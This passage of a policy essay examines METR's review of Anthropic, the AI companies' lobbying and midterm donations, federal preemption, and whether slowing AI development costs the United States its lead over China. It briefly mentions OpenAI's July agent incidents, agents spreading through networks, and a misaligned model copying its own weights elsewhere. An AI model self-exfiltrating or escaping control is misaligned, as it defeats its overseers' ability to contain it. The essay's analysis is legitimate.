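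The best-known example of redaction comes from a separate project that began before the September promise. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is how the public learned that most of the key evidence was missing.

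Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review for more than 11 weeks and conducted about 15 interviews. They gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good safety argument, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided any particular redaction.

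METR still published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this without access to the private version.

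According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Cotra read Anthropic's policy alongside the review and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and an evaluator who disagrees can say so publicly but can't stop the work.

The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would have to read as much internal material as employees do while also designing their own tests. He welcomed the arrangement as a pilot and wanted the team to grow as the models became more capable.

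The companies also choose their evaluators, which raises concerns about independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR accepted no payment for its November review, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. A bigger worry is that a company could invite a gentler evaluator next time. If evaluators had fixed terms, a company could not easily replace one that had criticised it.

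Even with these limits, giving METR access is a more convincing signal than a short pause. A company that privately thought its safety claims were false would take a serious risk by giving critics an office and the right to publish. The July incidents and the Accord put pressure on Anthropic to do something like this, but neither required it to choose an evaluator willing to contradict it.

### Revenue, shares and computing power

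The two companies grew quickly while issuing warnings. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, only weeks after another report had put it above $40 billion. The Reuters and Axios reports both relied on unnamed sources, and the apparent jump at OpenAI is large enough to treat with suspicion.

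Either company might have grown faster without caution, so their growth does not show that it cost them nothing. Anthropic takes in $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise revenue by 20 per cent, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of the $81 billion the company raised in its stock-market listing in November.

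Shareholders did not visibly punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, closing at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The delay may not have caused the rise. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement on encryption, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes. If investors did welcome the delay, it would be weaker evidence that the company believes its warnings, because investors would have been rewarding it for caution.

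The listing could make later sacrifices harder. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, Scripps News reports. Anyone who bought at the peak has lost about a third of their money and may have little patience with further delays. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This makes a costly pause easier to defend in court than it would be at an ordinary company, but the law doesn't require directors to order one.

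Spending on computing power creates a similar pressure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but it saw no convincing evidence that a compute shortage would slow the company over the next 12 months. Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in late September, days after announcing its broader pause. A company that plans to pace its development still needs chips to serve customers and monitor its models. But it has to pay for its data centres even when it isn't training models, so each new one makes a future pause more expensive.

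Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. An extension would be a stronger signal than the initial six-week delay, because rivals would have had longer to catch up and investors would by then expect training to start.

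## What the companies have lobbied and paid for

An executive risks little by asking for regulation before legislators have written a bill. Once they write one, the company has to decide which clauses it will accept, and its letters, endorsements and donations are better evidence of what it wants than a speech.

### Licences, Europe and SB 1047

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. But in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper, later published by *Time* magazine, opposing wording that could have classed general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a category with heavy legal duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The final Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't treat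 general-purpose models as high-risk by default and sets separate duties for them.

These positions are compatible, because Altman wanted licences for models much stronger than GPT-3. But they suited OpenAI, which accepted strict rules for future systems while resisting them for the one it was selling. In May 2025, when OpenAI's models were far stronger, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

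California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers for catastrophes that had happened or were imminent, rather than enforce safety standards beforehand, and it objected to a planned state agency. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of the company's requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

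Anthropic had therefore helped to weaken the kind of pre-harm enforcement that Amodei now wants from Congress. He explains that nobody knew in 2024 which precautions to require. The company's letter is consistent with that explanation, but also with a preference for lighter rules.

### The later state bills

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own for incident reports.

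In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported". OpenAI praised the law after Newsom signed it, but that is weaker than supporting a bill that legislators could still reject.

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, complained that its definitions were too broad and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, bringing it closer to SB 53 and cutting the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the amended law. Clark got much of what he wanted, but others had also lobbied Hochul, so it is unclear whose objections mattered most.

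Both companies supported Illinois's SB 315, which added independent audits. But in April 2026, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, including death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would have protected developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

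That condition would have made a large difference to victims. If a developer carelessly skipped a routine test and its model then shut down a city's hospitals, the victims could normally sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, they might have had to prove recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. In a proposal for federal law published two months later, OpenAI supported liability for severe harms and rejected a blanket exemption.

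OpenAI endorsed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with bills on AI auditors, children's chatbots and screening gene-synthesis orders. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement came too late to affect their text, though it might have helped persuade Newsom to sign them.

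Writing for OpenAI in July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asked the states to copy three elements from one another: published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "mission creep" and said that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Federal experts have access to classified information that states lack. But until Congress acts, keeping states out would leave those reviews to voluntary arrangements between the companies and the federal government.

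### What they ask of Congress

OpenAI's federal proposal, published in June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore do little to restrain developers. Amodei's plan for aircraft-style testing, published eight days later, included a power to block releases.

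Khan also found that OpenAI had described the override of state laws in much more detail than the tests, definitions and auditors meant to replace them. Suppose Congress overrode the state laws in 2027 and CAISI needed until 2029 to develop its tests. Developers would then spend two years without either the state rules or working federal ones. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was ready.

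In September, Lehane called for mandatory national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. He wanted Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, even an imperfect one. He also asked governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large frontier laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI's proposed exemption for companies far from the frontier partly answers this objection. Requiring by law what a company already does can also be useful, because the company then can't drop the practice when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge to pause.

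Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its public position. According to Bullock of LawAI, the industry draft it promoted in October would have mostly limited the power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophe. Amodei had asked for a broader power in June and did so again in November. Anthropic may have accepted the limit to win support from other companies, but under it a regulator could not have blocked a model just because its developer had failed to show that it was safe.

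### The fight over preemption

Only Congress can replace the state AI laws with a general federal one. Its first serious attempt to override them was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that included no federal replacement. The House approved it in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

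Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order left state AI laws in effect unless the task force could persuade a judge to strike them down.

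xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before a judge had ruled on the original. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. EPIC also disputes the FTC's power to do this.

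The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the proposal. CCIA had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption that state laws would slow adoption considerably.

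Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan offered a compromise on 4 June. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours. OpenAI called the draft a productive step and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support".

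After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override and introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise from researchers and advocacy groups, including Bullock, who called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". None of those quoted speaks for a frontier developer, though this may only reflect whom her office asked.

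Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard" when she introduced the bill (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Since the midterms, she has moved closer to Amodei's position by proposing to let stricter state laws stand. Her revised bill would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

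Opposition to a broad override extends beyond Democrats. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to deal with national and international risks but let states protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, replied that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most.

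Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a law over determined opposition. Republicans could therefore still demand a broader override in exchange for their votes, and Trump could veto a bill without one.

### Lobbying costs and election donors

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta was already spending more than $24 million a year, though on every subject that affects it. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as chip exports, and don't separate support for safety rules from opposition to them.

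Election spending was much larger. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws, while the Public First network supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans.

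The largest gifts to Leading the Future came from individuals. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans made $50 million in political donations in this election cycle, mostly to help Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The money was not OpenAI's, but Brockman helps to run the company, and his donations helped to pay for a campaign against an author of a law that OpenAI says it supports.

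Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic separately gave millions of dollars, including a $20 million donation, to a nonprofit in the same network on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a condition may have little effect if the group has other donors. If the group had planned to spend $10 million of other donors' money on policy advertisements, a company's gift could pay for those advertisements and free the $10 million for campaigns.

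Meta has used company money more directly. In 2025 it set up its own super PACs to support state candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Musk spent more than all of this. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts his spending at more than $445 million, but he has many interests besides xAI, so the figure is poor evidence of what xAI wants from AI policy.

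Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than the two groups' combined spending, partly because it excludes state campaigns such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for the winner, Byron Donalds.

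### The midterms

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation elected. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

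The group's wins also drew a backlash. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The same month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Sataua's figures for several of these races, along with the Manhattan primary, show mixed results.

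| Race | Network and candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Public First for Alex Bores (D) | About $15 million | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Won |
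| Florida 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,426 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,485 | Won |

Overall, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed (85 per cent) and 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future resembles, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

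Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Donalds backed the state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help, but they had supported regulation before the group helped them.

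The effect of AI is difficult to separate from the national swing to the Democrats. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Much of this could reflect local opposition to data centres rather than fear of losing control of AI. Graham's opponent, for instance, called her "Data Center Darline".

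The results make it safer for politicians to support regulation, but blocking a law is easier than passing one. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and its spokesman stressed that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### What the records leave out

Anthropic's public and private positions are closest on preemption, which Amodei opposed in 2025 and still opposes, and furthest apart on how freely a regulator could block a model. OpenAI has moved closer to its public warnings since the spring, from supporting limits on liability to asking for mandatory rules, though its June proposal gave the regulator no power to stop a release. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 and its support for friendly state candidates fit Zuckerberg's preference for self-regulation. Microsoft's and Google's lobbying is harder to reconcile with their executives' statements. Smith wants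 AI developers to be subject to law and Hassabis wants a standards body, but both companies' lobbyists reportedly supported a moratorium that would have blocked state laws without creating federal ones.

These comparisons rely on leaks and on what companies publish or must report. A federal lobbying report lists the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. Lobbyists don't have to disclose which officials they met or whether they supported a bill. Politically active nonprofits can also keep their donors secret. Leading the Future has such a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs policy advertisements, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

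These records may miss some of the companies' most important influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others, rather than to rules strict enough to shut out start-ups, as Sacks fears.

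The study records what a small, non-random group of specialists believed. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting don't mean it is more powerful than direct advocacy, because an expert could mention a method that rarely works. The interviews also took place before the large election campaigns and agent incidents of 2026. They are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring companies' influence.

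In July, Lehane wrote that OpenAI was in discussions with the administration and other companies that were helping to shape the framework for the federal government's tests of frontier models. The Next Web has reported that the resulting rules are secret and that the only companies that have read them are the incumbents. Secrecy is reasonable for test questions that could help an attacker, but not for deadlines, pass marks or rights of appeal. If the government published those parts and each company's suggested changes, outsiders could see whether a developer that called for stricter rules had asked for stricter tests.

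## Would slowing down cost the United States its lead over China?

Trump's main reason for refusing stricter rules is China. The day after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump said the United States was ahead in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sacks similarly argues that American rules hold back American companies while their Chinese competitors continue at full speed. Stan reports that Bessent told Axios in October, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese."

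Amodei agrees that the lead matters, and wrote in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. But he wants to widen the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, then give up part of it to proceed more cautiously. In November, according to thezvi's summary, he argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

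Suppose that both countries now advance at the same speed and tighter chip controls slow China by a quarter. China would then need two years to make the progress that now takes it 18 months. Over those two years, American developers could keep their current pace and extend their lead by six months, or they could also slow by a quarter and keep the same lead. But new controls take a while to have much effect, because chips already in China keep working, and Amodei wants American companies to slow down soon.

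Trump's argument also assumes that the leading country can control the AI it builds. Being first with a system that nobody could stop would not help the United States against China. A lead in AI it could control would still bring military and economic power, so the value of the lead depends partly on how likely loss of control is.

### How large the lead is

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones at about four months. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models while most American frontier developers don't, so this gap is a rough guide to the American lead, though it excludes unreleased models from both countries. In July AISI put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, which is more useful for judging the danger of cyberattacks than for comparing the countries overall. Amodei's range of six to 12 months is an executive's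 judgment about American and Chinese models in general.

The table compares these figures with six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share of the lead used up by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: about 4 months | Best open models against best closed models | 35% |
| AISI: 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks | 20–35% |
| Amodei: 6 to 12 months | American and Chinese models in general | 12–23% |

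These shares are upper limits because they are based on every American company stopping for six weeks while China doesn't slow at all. If OpenAI or Google is level with Anthropic and keeps going, the delay sets Anthropic back but doesn't shrink the American lead.

Amodei's proposed law would reduce the lead much more than Anthropic's delay would. On Häggström's assumptions, its waiting periods would total 360 to 540 days, enough to erase practically all of a 12-month lead. If research continued at half speed during each wait, the loss would be 180 to 270 days, still half to three-quarters of a 12-month lead and about all of a six-month one. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against the law, unless something slows China too, but a weak one against Anthropic's delay.

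Bessent has described Chinese models as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but without guardrails, though he didn't say how he measured this. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports his view that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A lead helps defenders if they use the stronger models to find and repair flaws first. But it doesn't stop anyone from attacking with a model that is four months behind, and a hospital that takes a year to install updates would gain little from the lead.

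The American lead over China is wider in chips than in models. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He credited export controls with much of this gap. A Chinese developer can partly compensate by using more chips, but it then needs more electricity and factory capacity for each model. Feith's figures suggest that the American lead in models could grow as training demands more computing power, though they don't show that it has grown so far.

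### If Chinese developers copy American models

The calculations above assume that China advances independently of the United States, but some of its progress may come from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT in this way, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

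The effect of a delay on the American lead depends partly on how much Chinese companies copy. Suppose a Chinese company could only copy and always matched an American model eight months after its release. If American companies released nothing new for six weeks, the Chinese company would at first close six weeks of the gap. Eight months after the pause began, it would have nothing new to copy for six weeks, and the lead would return to eight months. A company that made all its own discoveries would keep the six-week gain permanently.

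Real developers presumably do some of both, so the lasting loss from a delay is between zero and six weeks. This also supports Mowshowitz's view that the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier forward by itself, since catching up with an existing model is easier than building the next one.

Theft of the newest model's weights could wipe out most of the lead at once, and Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its weights. Given Amodei's range for the size of the lead, a delay that shortened it by the full six weeks would, on average, save as much lead as it lost if it cut the chance of such a theft by 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of security work, though the same work also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere.

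If China also waited six weeks, the lead would not change. If it waited only three, the United States would lose three weeks of its lead, or 6 to 12 per cent of it by Amodei's range.

### The three export bills

In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills meant to keep China behind, and The Business Times reports that OpenAI backs them too. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales, and the Chip Security Act covers where the chips go after they are sold.

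The MATCH Act would further restrict the equipment that foreign companies, such as the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls abroad. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, negotiators softened a clause that would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Companies would instead need American permission. Chip factories can't run for long without maintenance, so the bill's effect will depend heavily on how often officials grant permission.

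The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' ability to rent such chips in foreign data centres. If the Act became law in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028. It might then protect the US lead for only about a year after a law on waiting periods passed in 2027.

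An earlier House version treated chip exports more like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence with a joint resolution, Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The president could have vetoed the resolution to protect a sale his own administration had decided to approve, so Congress would seldom have blocked one. A fixed ban avoids this weakness. Lawfare reports that the White House "AI czar", the informal title of the post Sacks held until March, criticised the bill. Someone who opposes safety rules because of China would normally welcome limits on China's chips, unless he agrees with Huang that sales strengthen the United States.

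The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. One sponsor told a House hearing in June 2025 that companies would also have to alert the government if they detected that chips had been diverted (U.S. Congress, 2025). An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location to American auditors.

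All three bills are now close to becoming law. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its own version without similar provisions. Eastland's unnamed sources say House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach the bills to the final package, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, and the White House could still ask for changes.

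The administration has also acted without Congress. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may need one even for chips it already has if it starts to use them for such a customer. This closes part of a gap in the older controls, which let Chinese companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

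### Huang's case for selling

Huang thinks banning all chip sales to China would weaken the United States. He argues that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will write their software for those chips and come to depend on them. Otherwise, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and sell them around the world. He told lawmakers on 1 December that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", though he accepted some limits for national security, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

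Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also said in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. He said Chinese customers would not accept deliberately weakened chips, so Nvidia should offer them the most competitive ones it could (Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025).

Nvidia would profit if Huang persuaded Washington. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. His position has also shifted with the politics. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said American companies should get the best chips first. A year earlier, Nvidia had led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a bill meant to guarantee them that priority, and Huang had called it detrimental to the country.

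In January, Amodei responded to the argument about dependence by writing that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". He expects China to build its own chip industry whatever the US government does, and he thinks selling it chips would help Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

Early in 2026 the Trump administration allowed licensed sales to Chinese buyers of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell, provided that enough remained for American customers. China's government then restricted purchases. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

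China's refusal to buy the chips counts against Huang's argument that sales would make it dependent on them, because it refused them to avoid that dependence. The refusal also weakens Amodei's warning in the short run, since chips China doesn't buy can't help it. The episode proves little about Blackwell, which is a better chip and would be harder to refuse.

As of early December, American policy still allowed H200 sales to China under licenses granted case by case, and the H200 was the most advanced chip China could legally buy. But Nvidia had stopped selling it there. The company announced this in November, while Huang was out of his job.

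Smuggling makes the controls harder to judge. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which Huang had earlier denied. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's. If many chips got through, China's progress under the controls is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. That possibility weakens Huang's claim that restrictions haven't worked and is the best argument for the Chip Security Act.

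### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed rogue AI agents and the danger that groups other than governments might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

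After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither commits anyone to slowing down. Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

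The channel could still be useful. If agents from an American company began to spread through Chinese networks, officials in Washington could tell Beijing what the agents were exploiting and which stolen passwords to cancel. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and a hotline would not have helped OpenAI notice its own agents sooner in July.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The agreement addresses one way people could deliberately give up control to AI, but not the risk of models escaping human control. The Taiwanese newspaper United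 Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chinese officials have endorsed cooperation on safety but rejected Amodei's version of it. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to Amodei's September essay, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Two Chinese ministries also objected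 to the November rule on foreign data centres. None of these statements includes an offer to slow development.

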